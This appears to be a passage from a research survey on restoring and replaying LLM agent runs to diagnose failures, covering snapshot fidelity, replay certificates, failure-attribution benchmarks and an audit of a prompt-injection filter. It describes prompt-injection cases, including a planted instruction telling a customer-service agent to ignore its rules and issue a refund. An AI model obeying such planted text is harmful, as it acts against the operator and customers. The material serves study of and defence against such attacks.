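A summary also differs from the original history in both length and content. To separate these effects, *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* replaced an assistant's earlier replies with neutral text, repeated until it had the same number of words. This tests whether the content of the replies mattered when their length stayed the same. Neutral text would be a poor baseline for measuring how much a summary harms an agent's performance, because replacing the agent's history with it would remove all the agent's notes.

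Rewording a history at its original length is an imperfect control for length, because the rewording itself can lower accuracy. In *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026), paraphrases about as long as the original reasoning reduced the number of correct results from 68 to 59 out of 69, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of length.

### What to record at each replacement

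Ordinary agent logs list model and tool calls but often omit what a summary dropped. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) propose a record for each time an agent's software moves or rewrites information. For a summary, the record lists the identifiers and user constraints that were kept or dropped, along with a pointer to the full transcript and its hash. It also contains the time, the hash of the previous record, and identifiers and hashes for the input and output text.

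Software can check by text matching whether a summary has kept an account number or file name. Constraints are harder to check because a summary may reword them. Shah and Kathrotia suggest extracting the user's constraints before summarising, then asking a model whether each one still holds in the summary. A fixed rule then blocks or repairs the summary if any is missing. As evidence that this is needed, they cite *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), in which summarisers kept only 17% of user constraints on average.

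In Shah and Kathrotia's own test, the basic record of a summary took about 82 microseconds to write and 530 bytes to store. They inserted faults into 120 agent runs and used the records to look for the step that caused each one. With complete records, they found it in 98.3% of the runs. This fell to 83.3% without the lists of what each rewrite had kept or dropped, and to 48.3% without the links between input and output text. They designed both the faults and the records, so real failures may be harder to trace.

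These records can show that a constraint disappeared, but measuring what its loss did to the agent takes more. For paired continuations, an investigator also needs:

- the full context and the summary word for word, including any earlier summary, and not only their hashes;
- the summariser's model version, prompt, settings and token budget, to write further summaries from the same state;
- a snapshot of the environment at the moment of replacement, with the number of steps left and the state of any random number generator.

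Shah and Kathrotia's format attaches environment snapshots to actions and rollbacks but not to summaries. An investigator would have to start from the snapshot taken at the last action before the summary and check that nothing had changed in between.

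## Restoring an agent's state: measured agreement with the original run

To test a different input partway through an agent's run, an investigator must first restore the agent and its surroundings to their state at that point. A matching snapshot doesn't prove that the restoration worked. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored five copies of each of 24 saved states. The copies of each state had identical hashes and behaved identically, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Only the position of the random number generator was missing from the snapshots.

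### What has to be restored

An agent's situation at any moment has three parts:

- the environment's data, such as the databases and files that its tools read and change;
- the running process, including its random number generator, login tokens, and open files and database connections;
- the history shown to the agent, which consists of the messages, tool results and summaries in its input.

To test the effect of the history, the investigator changes only the history and holds the rest fixed.

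It is easy to overlook data that the running process holds in memory. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored AppWorld by copying its database files back, the software kept using the versions it had cached in memory and raised no error. The researchers noticed only because they compared the data in use with a fingerprint of the saved state. After they cleared the cached connections, all 25 copies they tested gave identical results.

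Holding the environment fixed also limits what an experiment can measure. Suppose an agent has refunded the wrong customer. If an investigator edits the history to show the right refund, the database will still contain the wrong one, a combination that could never have arisen. Even when an edited history and an unchanged environment could occur together, the experiment measures only the effect of what the agent was shown. To measure the effect of the whole mistake, the investigator has to restore the state from before the refund or correct both the history and the database.

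Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix several bugs in a row. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the researchers reset the code to a correct version each time, and 36.5% when the agents had to build on their own earlier work.

### Identical snapshots, different runs

Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran their snapshot test on AgentCE-Bench, where an agent uses tools to fill hidden slots in a grid. A fixed program, rather than a language model, supplied the correct action at each step and retried failed tool calls up to ten times per slot. The 24 states covered six subject areas, two task lengths and two points in the run.

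The tools failed at random. Each tool call used the next number from a random number generator, which produces a fixed sequence from a starting value called the seed. Suppose, for illustration, that the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.71, 0.12, 0.48, 0.90, and a call fails if its number is below 0.20. The original run makes three calls, and then the investigator saves a snapshot.

| Call after the snapshot | Original run | Every restored copy | Copy with the position saved |
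|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12, fails | 0.62, works | 0.12, fails |
| 2 | 0.48, works | 0.35, works | 0.48, works |
| 3 | 0.90, works | 0.71, works | 0.90, works |

The restored copies have the right seed, but they restart the random sequence at the first number instead of the fourth. Because they all start from the same wrong place, they agree perfectly when compared with one another.

The hash couldn't reveal the fault either, because the software computes it from the fields in the snapshot, which didn't include the generator's position. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had tested the hash by altering single fields in 15 snapshots, and it detected all 45 alterations, but this kind of test can't show whether the snapshot lacks a field.

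The next table gives the number of states, out of 24, in which each continuation differed from the original run.

| Continuation | 5% tool failures | 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Second run from the start, same seed | 0 | 0 |
| State rebuilt by rerunning the recorded steps | 0 | 0 |
| Snapshot restored, same seed | 9 | 20 |
| Snapshot restored with the generator's position | 0 | 0 |

Rebuilding the state worked because rerunning the earlier steps uses up the same random numbers. Restoring the snapshot with the right seed produced differences in 38% and 83% of states, hardly better than the approximately 45% and 84% that the researchers estimated for unrelated random numbers.

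An earlier version of the test restored the copies without setting a seed. The copies then disagreed with one another in 17 and 22 of the 24 states, so the fault was visible. Giving them a common seed made them agree with one another, but not with the original run. Setting a seed to make the copies repeatable can therefore hide the fault without fixing it.

The final grades never differed in any version of the test. This isn't surprising, since a failed call only led to another attempt. At a 20% failure rate, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. An investigator who compared only the grades would have concluded that the restoration was perfect.

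Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test whether the same fault could change the outcome with a language model, which might respond to a failed call by trying something else. They also chose the 9 and 20 states to cover combinations of settings, so the results can't be used to estimate how often snapshots go wrong in general. Even if the 24 states had been a random sample, finding no differences would be compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

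### 71 failed runs and four standards of agreement

Whether a replay succeeds also depends on what the investigator compares. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147 AppWorld runs by a GPT-4o agent. They reran the archived code without the model, so the agent's choices could not vary. They replayed each run twice with the declared settings, which included a random seed, and twice with the random number generator also reset to that seed before every step. Under each setup, a run counted as reproduced only if both attempts matched the archive.

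| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| The same, ignoring how error messages were formatted | 42 | 70 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

The verdict here includes the number of tests passed and failed. One run was too slow to finish, so its final database and verdict are unknown in both columns.

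With the declared settings, 29 runs failed the strictest comparison. In 25 of them, the printed text differed in the expiry details of a login token. Liu and Lu then ran the rest of the code in those 25 cases, and all but the slow run reproduced the archived database changes and verdict. The other four runs printed the right text and got the right verdict but left different data in the database.

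Login tokens vary because AppWorld draws part of their expiry time at random. All 41 runs with at most one login request were reproduced both with the declared settings and with the resets. Of the 30 runs with more than one, 1 matched with the declared settings and 27 matched with the resets. Runs with several logins also tended to be longer and use more apps, so the counts alone don't prove that the logins caused the mismatches, but the text that differed was about the tokens.

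The relevant figure for whether the old code leaves the same database behind is 66. But 42 is the safer figure for putting a live agent back into the run, because the printed text is part of the agent's input and a change in it may affect what the model does. The verdict alone is a weak test, since the four runs with different data still pass as successful replays.

Resetting the generator before every step makes each step draw the same random numbers again. That happened to suit this archive, but it isn't a general remedy. Liu and Lu don't know how the program that produced the archive handled its random numbers, and another archive might need the opposite treatment.

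The timing of the comparison also affected the number of matches. AppWorld's grader can redirect the software to different copies of the databases, so an export made after grading may read the wrong ones. Comparing after grading would have reduced the matches from 42 to 35 with the declared settings and from 68 to 58 with the resets. In the ten runs behind the second drop, the agent's own data had not changed, and exporting directly from the original databases restored all ten matches.

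### Hidden state behind a matching record

Two logs of database changes can differ in form and still produce the same rows, so Liu and Lu compared the stored rows in the four runs flagged as having different data. The rows differed in all four, in tables that held text messages and password-reset codes. The verdicts still matched because a grader checks only what its task requires.

Some differences don't appear in the stored rows until the agent does something else. Liu and Lu showed this with a 65-step run that passed every comparison with both settings. The printed output, database changes, verdict and stored rows were all the same, but the running process differed, including the state of its random number generator and its login tokens.

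Liu and Lu then added one call to each version, asking AppWorld to send a password-reset code to the same email address. The call did not use the agent's current login token. Both versions reported success and printed the same reply, but AppWorld generates the code at random, so the rows it stored for the user and the email differed. When they set both random number generators to the same seed just before the call, the difference disappeared. Both results held in each of two repeats.

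This difference rules out exact replay of the steps that follow. But either code would have worked, so there is no reason to expect different task success rates.

The login tokens had a more serious effect. The agent logged in 20 times, which produced 20 different tokens with the declared settings but the same token every time with the resets. The printed output showed only the first token, so it matched in both versions.

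Liu and Lu wrote a short program that logged out with the latest token, then used the first token to read data and add a playlist. When there were 20 different tokens, the first was still valid after the logout, and the playlist appeared. When there was only one token, logging out cancelled it, so both requests failed. Comparing databases could not expose the problem because AppWorld keeps its list of cancelled tokens in memory.

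To confirm the cause, they changed only the latest token. When it matched the first, the requests failed in both versions. When it differed, the requests succeeded in both, although an infrastructure fault spoiled one of the two planned repeats. A stricter check that compared the tokens inside each request might have caught the mismatch beforehand.

Liu and Lu chose this run to explain the mechanism, so it doesn't show how common such hidden differences are. Their archive comes from one agent and an old version of AppWorld. On a second benchmark, BFCL, they replayed 12 hand-picked cases and found no discrepancies, but about three-quarters of the calls were file operations. An environment without random tokens or codes may have much less hidden state to restore.

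### What a replay study should report

Pakhomov and Nijkamp are concerned more broadly with how researchers explain agents' failures. Often a person or a model reads a finished run and names the cause, but this can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened alongside the failure. They give an example from ActBench, a safety benchmark in which attackers plant instructions where an agent will find them. Of the 9,199 successful attacks they could classify, 84.9% arrived in responses from online services. However, 84.6% of the classified tasks placed the attack there, so the high share of successes is not evidence that agents are especially vulnerable to such responses. After adjustment for the type of attack and of unsafe behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with a 95% interval of 0.63 to 2.02, so the data are not enough to establish an effect in either direction.

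This is why they want researchers to test such explanations by changing the history at a restored state. (A method of estimating causes would also do, if its developers had validated it against such experiments.) Researchers should also publish a replay certificate, a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a reference run. Their standard asks for:

- An agreement rate suited to the claim: step by step for exact replay, or between outcome rates for distributional replay.
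- A live-versus-restored control. The investigator continues from the restored state with nothing changed and compares the result with the original run or with a state rebuilt by rerunning the recorded steps.
- A test that the check can detect a difference. For example, an investigator could deliberately move the random number generator forward by one number and see whether the comparison fails.

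A certificate holds only for the conditions tested. A snapshot that replays perfectly with one continuation may fail with another that uses the random number generator differently, as the password-reset call shows. The count should also include attempts that crashed or never reached the intended state. Liu and Lu add that researchers should state exactly what they compared and when, and report results for several standards of agreement instead of a single verdict of "replayable".

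The controls protect against different errors. If an investigator starts both the edited and the unedited continuation from one restored state, the comparison between them is fair even if that state is slightly wrong. But if it is wrong, the result applies to a situation that never quite occurred, and only the live-versus-restored control can rule that out. If the investigator restores the state separately for each continuation, the two restored states also need to match each other.

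According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, earlier studies that replay agents from partway through a run don't report such a rate. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), for instance, resamples one step of a run and measures how the outcomes change. It validates the method on synthetic cases with known causes and gives no figure for how closely a restored run matches the original.

Min and colleagues' August study of summaries has a similar gap. They rebuilt the state at each of 590 replacements by rerunning the recorded code, and checked it with a hash of the task, the step and the code, which would be the same even if the rerun ended in a different state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found AppWorld repeatable on a few short scripts, so the states may well have matched, but nobody measured whether they did. Liu and Lu's results, on an older version of AppWorld, are a good reason to measure this.

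The gap seems to be common, though the evidence is thin. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found one paper that restored a working state mid-run and continued the same agent, and the other found three. The models read summaries rather than the full papers, so they could have missed some.

At least one recent study checks its restorations. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) rerun every recorded action up to the chosen step and proceed only if every result matches the record byte for byte. Hidden state can still differ when the results match, as Liu and Lu showed. That is less likely here because Canale and Soulis built their own simulated shop, in which every tool's result depends only on its inputs and one stored data structure.

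### Four kinds of edited history

After restoring the state, the investigator has to decide how to change the history. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four kinds of edit, each used to answer a different question.

Repairing an agent's history tests whether a past error is still doing harm. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted one error at turn 3 of conversations with an assistant that had long-term memory. They repaired the conversation, the memory or both before turn 6, then asked direct questions about the affected fact. They measured how much more often the error came up than in an error-free conversation. Repairing the conversation cut this excess by 27.5%, repairing the memory cut it by 70.2%, and repairing both cut it by 98.3%, so the memory was the more important route in these conversations. They kept only the cases in which the planted error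 had entered the memory, so the results don't measure how often that happens.

Re-attributing a passage keeps its wording and changes its apparent source. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, placed a wrong claim in a model's own earlier reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other versions, they also repeated the claim as a user's message, a tool's result or a stored memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, repeating the claim this way significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected it, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B rejected none of 30 wrong claims in maths problems when they appeared only in its own reasoning, but 87% when they also appeared as a memory.

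The source label may not account for the whole increase, because the claim appeared once in the baseline and twice in the other versions. A further test on one model suggested that separating the claim from the surrounding text explained some of the increase and that the label added more. The measure counts only explicit rejections, but the models often reached the right answer without mentioning the error.

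A placebo history replaces the real content with harmless or idealised content of the same length, to separate the effects of content and length. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had language models play a game of trust against copies of themselves, with the last 80 rounds visible. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 6.9% of its moves. When the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 rounds with invented rounds in which both players cooperated, its cooperation rate rose to 97.4%. Mistral-7B's rate rose only from 34.8% to 45.4%.

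Since the number of rounds stayed the same, length can't explain the change. But a record of unbroken cooperation is a reason to cooperate, so it is not a neutral placebo. The experiment shows that the content of the history matters. It doesn't show how much of the low cooperation came from past betrayals, or how much of the recovery came from the invented cooperation.

Finally, an investigator can insert an error where none occurred. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total over many turns and filled the earlier turns with a chosen share of wrong answers. Among models that answered directly, accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

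The benchmark Who&When Pro uses the same approach with agents. *ReCast* (2026) describes each of the benchmark's 12,326 failed runs as a successful run into which the researchers inserted one error. They kept only the errors that turned success into failure. Each failure therefore has a known cause, but the benchmark can't be used to measure how often agents recover from such errors. Replacing the full history with a summary, as Min and colleagues do in their paired continuations, is also an insertion of this kind.

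These experiments had little or no environment to restore beyond the text, except for the agent runs in Who&When Pro and in Min and colleagues' study. Experiments on agents that edit databases or send emails need both the edited history and the restoration checks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have designed, but not run, an experiment that would combine them. It would compare real, repaired, borrowed and invented errors at the same restored states, with histories of matched length.

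### When the model runs on a provider's server

Restoring the environment exactly doesn't guarantee that a hosted model will return the same response. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated four calls to a model on an outside provider's server, with the same text and seed, and none returned the original response. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls did. The hosted sample is tiny, and the provider may have ignored the seed. But providers' servers also batch requests, which can change a model's output, so an investigator can't assume that exact replay is possible with a hosted model.

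The alternative is distributional replay, which uses unchanged continuations as the baseline. Canale and Soulis went back to a randomly chosen step in each of 62 failed runs, repeated the agent's own action and let the same agent carry on. It succeeded in 27.7% of these continuations. Without this baseline, an investigator who changed the input at those steps and saw a 28% success rate might think the change had helped. In the same study, the success rates of two sets of unchanged continuations differed by only 0.6 percentage points.

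The live-versus-restored control has a similar problem. The original run happened only once, so it can't show how often an outcome occurs. To estimate that, the investigator has to rebuild the state several times by rerunning the recorded steps, let the agent continue each time, and compare the results with continuations from the restored snapshot.

Finding no significant difference between the two sets does not show that they agree. If the true success rate is 50% in both, showing that the rates are within 10 percentage points of each other takes about 430 runs per set, at a 5% significance level and 80% power. A 5-point margin would take about four times as many. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's design, with 288 states and three runs per version of the history, could detect differences of roughly 8 to 10 points but could not establish agreement within 5.

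## Failed agent runs: testing which step or input made the difference

Developers usually look for the step that made an agent fail by reading the transcript or asking a language model to read it, but this is unreliable. *Causal Agent Replay* reports that on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, the best language-model judges found the step that human annotators had marked only about 14% of the time. Judges have improved since then but still miss about half of the marked steps. A developer who can restore the agent's state can instead change the suspected step, let the agent continue, and see whether the outcome changes.

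### How well models read transcripts

Who&When has 126 short runs, averaging about nine steps, and 58 long ones, averaging about 52. The table shows the share of runs in which each method identified exactly the marked step.

| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule that uses only position | 16% (first step) | 12% (last step) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, whole transcript at once | 39.7% | 3.4% |
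| Claude Sonnet 5.5 with CoLFA | 52.4% | 32.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, direct prompt | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, direct prompt | 52.4% | 35.7% |

The two Sonnet rows come from *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026). Its method selects the steps that seem to have fed into the final answer and shows the model how they connect. Luo and colleagues also gave the models the correct answers to the tasks, which an investigator may not have. The last two rows come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Its percentages imply test sets of only 63 short and 28 long runs, so the 35.7% has a 95% interval of roughly 21% to 54%. The two studies used different prompts and runs, so their rows aren't directly comparable.

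Newer models do little better. *CatchBench* (2026) reports that in repeated tests, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 found the marked step in 45% to 50% of runs. Longer runs are harder. Luo and colleagues' best result was 23.6% on LongRCA, a benchmark whose runs average 156 steps.

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher score for a small program trained to find the faulty step from the words and character sequences in each record. The program was right 90.9% of the time on *Who&When Pro*, the benchmark of successful runs with one inserted error, but only 27.1% of the time on natural failures from another benchmark, TraceElephant. It still found 86.8% of the inserted errors when the content words were masked, so it may rely more on how such errors are written than on what is wrong with them. On agent software absent from its training data, it scored 49.0%, compared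 with 49.4% for a rule that always picks the last step.

### When the last step is always right

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested that last-step rule on failures from τ-bench, where an agent serves a simulated airline or retail customer. The rule can be applied without reading the run, and in three groups of failures it was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time.

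The last-step rule did so well because of how the researchers had assigned the labels. For each change the agent made to the database, they checked whether the correct actions could still have produced the right final state, and they labeled the first change that made this impossible as the decisive step. But most of the agents had given up without making such a change. In those cases the researchers, by convention, labeled the point where the agent stopped trying, which is usually the last step. In a larger set of 596 failures, only 66 had a decisive step that replay could confirm. On confirmed failures, the last-step rule was little better than chance.

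A low score can also mean that the judge and the labeller define "decisive" differently. One judge model agreed with the labels for 41% of one group of failures. When Naagarajan and Streif gave it the convention for giving up, agreement rose to 85%. They also note that 81% of the 143 annotated runs in TRAIL contain more than one marked error, so a label that names a single step leaves out the others.

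### Five ways to change a run

*Causal Agent Replay* gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message containing a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call moved the money, but it only carried out the decision the agent had made in the previous step.

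The method treats the run as a chain of causes, changes one link, and lets the agent make its own choices from there. It allows five interventions:

| Intervention | In the refund case |
|---|---|
| Redraw an action | The agent decides again from the same text |
| Force an action | The investigator makes the agent refuse |
| Replace an observation | The order lookup returns a different record |
| Edit the context | The investigator deletes the planted sentence |
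| Swap the model | Another model takes over from the decision |

Replacing an observation and editing the context are the two interventions that test how the input was built, because they change the agent's input. Redrawing samples the agent's action again from the same input. The method relies on redrawing to locate the step that made the difference, because an investigator can redraw every step without knowing in advance what the right action would have been.

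### Why an early step looks guilty

To redraw a step, the software keeps the earlier actions as recorded and has the agent choose again at that step and every later one. Suppose that, given this message, the agent decides to refund 30% of the time (an invented rate), whatever it did in the lookup. The effect is the drop in the refund rate from the recorded run, where the refund happened.

| Redrawn step | Also redrawn | Refund rate | Effect |
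|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | Decision, tool call, confirmation | 30% | 0.7 |
| Decide to refund | Tool call, confirmation | 30% | 0.7 |
| Call the refund tool | Confirmation | 100% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | Nothing | 100% | 0 |

The lookup appears to matter as much as the decision only because redrawing the lookup gives the agent another chance to decide. The method therefore selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here that step is the decision, because redrawing later steps no longer prevents the refund.

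The latest-step rule finds the point of no return, which isn't always the step an investigator is looking for. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) compares it with another rule on 60 runs of a simulated three-step chain. The latest-step rule picked the third step, a tool call, every time. The other rule picks the step with the largest effect. It reuses the same random numbers in both versions of a run, so a step with no influence gets an effect of exactly zero. In 52 of the 60 runs, it picked the first step, which retrieves information. In those runs, an auditor asking whether retrieval was at fault would get opposite answers from the two rules. Reusing random numbers is easy in a simulation but hard with a language model, because two runs soon contain different text and the same random number no longer leads to a comparable choice.

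The latest-step rule's result also depends on the number of reruns. If the refund call itself failed 2% of the time, 20 reruns would probably show no such failures, but 400 would show about eight. The rule would then select the tool call instead of the decision, even though the agent had not changed.

A more serious problem for anyone investigating inputs is that redrawing can miss an input that always leads to the same action. If the planted sentence made the agent refund every time, redrawing the decision would always produce another refund, and every step would have an effect of zero. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* therefore recommends reading a zero effect alongside how often the redrawn action differed from the recorded one. If it never differed, the redraw has not tested an alternative, and the investigator has to force another action or edit the context. In the refund case,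 deleting the planted sentence would reveal that it caused the refund.

### Sharing the blame between two steps

Some failures require two mistakes. Suppose a run fails only if steps A and B both go wrong. Both went wrong in the recorded run, and each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn.

If the investigator redraws A and keeps B as recorded, the run still fails 30% of the time, so the effect of A is 0.7. The same is true of B. The two effects sum to 1.4, but redrawing both steps lowers the failure rate only from 1 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, a total effect of 0.91. (If redrawing A also redraws B, as in the refund case, A's effect is 0.91 and the sum is even larger.)

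Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, divide the total without counting anything twice. The calculation starts with both steps redrawn and puts the recorded actions back one at a time. Each step's share is the amount its recorded action adds to the failure rate, averaged over both orders.

| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 |
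| B first | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 | 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 |
| Average | 0.455 | 0.455 |

The shares add up to 0.91, as they should. *Causal Agent Replay* tests its software on a simulated case with these probabilities and a third, irrelevant step. The estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, with a sum of 0.909.

An exact calculation requires the failure rate for every subset of steps. Ten steps have 1,024 subsets, and a run of 59 steps has more than 10¹⁷. The software therefore samples orderings of the steps at random and pairs each one with its reverse. In the example, one pair contains both rows of the table, so it would give the exact answer if the failure rates were known.

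Shapley values can leave out information needed for a repair. In the earlier example, two suspect lines in a chatbot's prompt together raised the rate of bad replies by 38 percentage points. Each line's Shapley value is 19 points whether both lines are needed to cause the increase or either is enough. Deleting one line would solve the problem if both are needed, but would do nothing if either is enough. An investigator should therefore publish the rate for each combination of lines along with the Shapley values.

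With a real agent, a recorded action may also no longer make sense when it is put back into the run. For example, if the redrawn lookup returns a different order, the recorded refund call still contains the old order number, so the run combines steps from two histories that could not have occurred together.

*Causal Agent Replay* validates the method on simulated cases where the right answer is known, which is a good check of the arithmetic. These cases provide no evidence that the method finds the right step in a real failure, where the steps are less distinct and tools may have lasting effects. The paper's demonstrations use mock tools and exclude real ones with side effects.

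### Subtracting the agent's own second chance

A failed agent may succeed on another attempt without help, as the unchanged continuations did 27.7% of the time. Canale and Soulis remove the effect of these chance successes from the scores in ReplayRCA, their benchmark of whether models can repair failed runs.

A model receives the full transcript of a failed run and learns that it failed, but not why. It names one step and one replacement action. The software restores the simulated shop to its state before that step, carries out the replacement, and lets the original agent continue five times. It then does the same with a placebo, the action that the agent originally took at that step. The score is

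causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the placebo

The diagnosing model can't pass on advice, because the software discards or shortens free text in the replacement.

In one case, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued the refunds, but the email it sent was missing something or otherwise wrong. Thirteen models diagnosed the run:

| Models | Step and replacement | Success after replacement | Success after placebo | Score |
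|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 43, send a corrected email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| 2 | 43, send a corrected email | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| 2 | 34, look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 1 | 34, look up a different order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| 1 | 42, change a refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

In the last row, the agent would probably have recovered from step 42 by itself, and the change prevented it. Without the placebo, the change would look like a harmless wrong guess. The placebo has to start from the same step as the replacement because its success rate varies by step: 0% at step 34, 60% at step 42 and 20% at step 43.

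Five continuations are a small sample for judging a single run. Comparing three successes out of five with none out of five gives a *p*-value of 0.17 in Fisher's exact test, so chance could explain the two scores of +60 at step 34. Averages over many runs are more reliable.

### Results on 62 failures

Canale and Soulis wanted failures that were unlikely to disappear on a second attempt. They kept a run only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task, and if the placebo, applied at the first irreversible action (such as a refund or an email), succeeded at most once in five. This left 62 failures with a median length of 59 steps.

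Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 63), and the lowest of the 13 models scored +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, so we can't conclude from the ranking that any model is better than another. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, which lowered one model's score by about 15 points.

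For five of the failures, no model produced a repair in any continuation. Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes, which one action can't correct. These failures still have causes, so a failed repair doesn't rule out the step that the model chose as one of them.

The last-step shortcut worked poorly here. When the researchers forced GPT-6.1 Sol to act at the final step, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1. This supports scoring a diagnosis by its consequences, because under that scoring a rule that matches a labelling convention gains nothing unless it also changes the outcome.

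A single diagnosis is less stable than the average scores suggest. GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures twice with the same prompt and chose the same step in only 74% of them. Its overall score changed by 3.5 points, but the score for a single failure typically changed by 21 points. A developer with one failed run is therefore better off getting several diagnoses and testing each one.

All of this evidence comes from one simulated shop, and 41 of the 62 failed runs came from one small model. The results may not hold for stronger agents, whose failures could be harder to repair. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, but none of its 210 first attempts led to a failure stable enough to use.

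### A repair need not be the cause

Suppose an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Canale and Soulis point out that either step can be repaired, by having the agent read the policy at step 5 or pay the right amount at step 40. Either repair would earn full marks if the agent then completed the task. But only the first addresses the origin of the mistake, and an agent corrected only at step 40 would presumably skip the policy again on the next task.

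In the study, replacements that made the agent read something it had skipped scored +41.1 on average, and those that redid the faulty operation scored +46.5. The failures in the two groups differed, so these averages don't show which kind works better. A replacement that redoes the operation supplies the right answer from outside, so its success shows that the run could still be saved but reveals little about why the agent went wrong.

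Agreeing with other models about the faulty step does not guarantee a successful repair. In 87% of failures, GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models. This was the highest rate of any model, but Astra ranked only eighth in repairs. If several reviewers independently blame the same step, that is a reason to test it first, though the test may still fail.

### From actions to inputs

ReplayRCA changes an agent's actions, so it doesn't directly test how the agent's input was built, but some replacement actions change that input indirectly. Of the 62 failures, 33 came from tasks with some information in images, and in 17 of those the agent never opened an image. The average score was +50.2 for these 17 and +27.6 for the rest, probably because the model only had to make the agent open an image. But opening the image also replaces whatever the agent did at that step. A cleaner test of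 the missing information would keep all the agent's actions and add the image to its context.

The two methods could be combined for the refund agent. An investigator would restore the state just before the decision and let the agent continue from three versions of the customer's message:

- the original message, as the placebo;
- the message without the planted sentence;
- the message with a harmless sentence of the same length in its place.

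If refunds are common with the original message and rare with the other two, the content of the planted sentence made the difference. If they are rare only with the shorter message, the cause may be something other than the instruction, such as the message's length. By the earlier formula, about 60 runs per version would detect a fall in the refund rate from 30% to 10%. The result would also depend on a faithful restoration. The software behind *Causal Agent Replay* helps check this by reporting how often replayed actions match the recorded ones.

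Such an experiment would test how this model responds to the sentence in this message. It could not show whether another agent would obey the same sentence, or why the company's software passed a customer's text to the model without marking it as untrusted. Neither *Causal Agent Replay* nor ReplayRCA reports an experiment of this kind on a real failure.

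## What records must contain: a filter audit, Houston teacher scores and the EU AI Act

An investigator can rebuild an input only from records that someone kept. Researchers who study agents can plan their own logging, but a person challenging a real decision depends on what the operator stored. A good test of those records is whether an outsider could rebuild the input from them.

Many records don't contain enough to replay a decision. The developers of one security filter stored every text it checked but not the score that decided each case. Teachers in Houston could not recompute the scores that put their jobs at risk, because the company that calculated them kept its method secret. The EU's AI Act will require logs from many systems, but its logging rules expressly require the input only when certain biometric searches find a match.

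### A filter that did not run as described

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions to a language model in text the model will read, such as a tool description. CASCADE, a filter against such attacks, can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person. Its developers, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, ran it on 5,000 test texts and compared the record of each decision with their own description of the filter (*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, 2026).

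According to that description, a rule stage searches the text for suspicious patterns. A semantic stage scores the text by comparing its meaning with 565 reference texts. A policy stage then makes the decision by combining the two results into a decision score and comparing it with two thresholds, one for referral and one for blocking. Finally, an output guard checks the tools' output for leaked passwords and keys.

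The table compares this description with the records of the main version, which doesn't use an optional language-model reviewer.

| Part | Description | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Rule stage | The engine that the developers had also tested alone | A different engine, which flagged 3,707 texts instead of 2,216 |
| Block threshold | Blocks every text whose score reaches it | Blocked 24 of the first 48 texts and none of the other 4,952 |
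| Output guard | Blocked nothing in the test | Blocked 27 texts, 23 of them harmless |

The developers had tested the rule engine alone, then the whole filter, and treated the difference as the contribution of the later stages. But their script loaded a different engine for each test. The engine tested alone flagged 6% of the harmless texts, and the one inside the filter flagged 53%. The later stages therefore mainly cleared false alarms, rather than catching attacks the rules had missed, as the description suggested. Neither the summary statistics nor the names of the test versions revealed the mix-up. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found it by comparing the two engines' outputs text by text.

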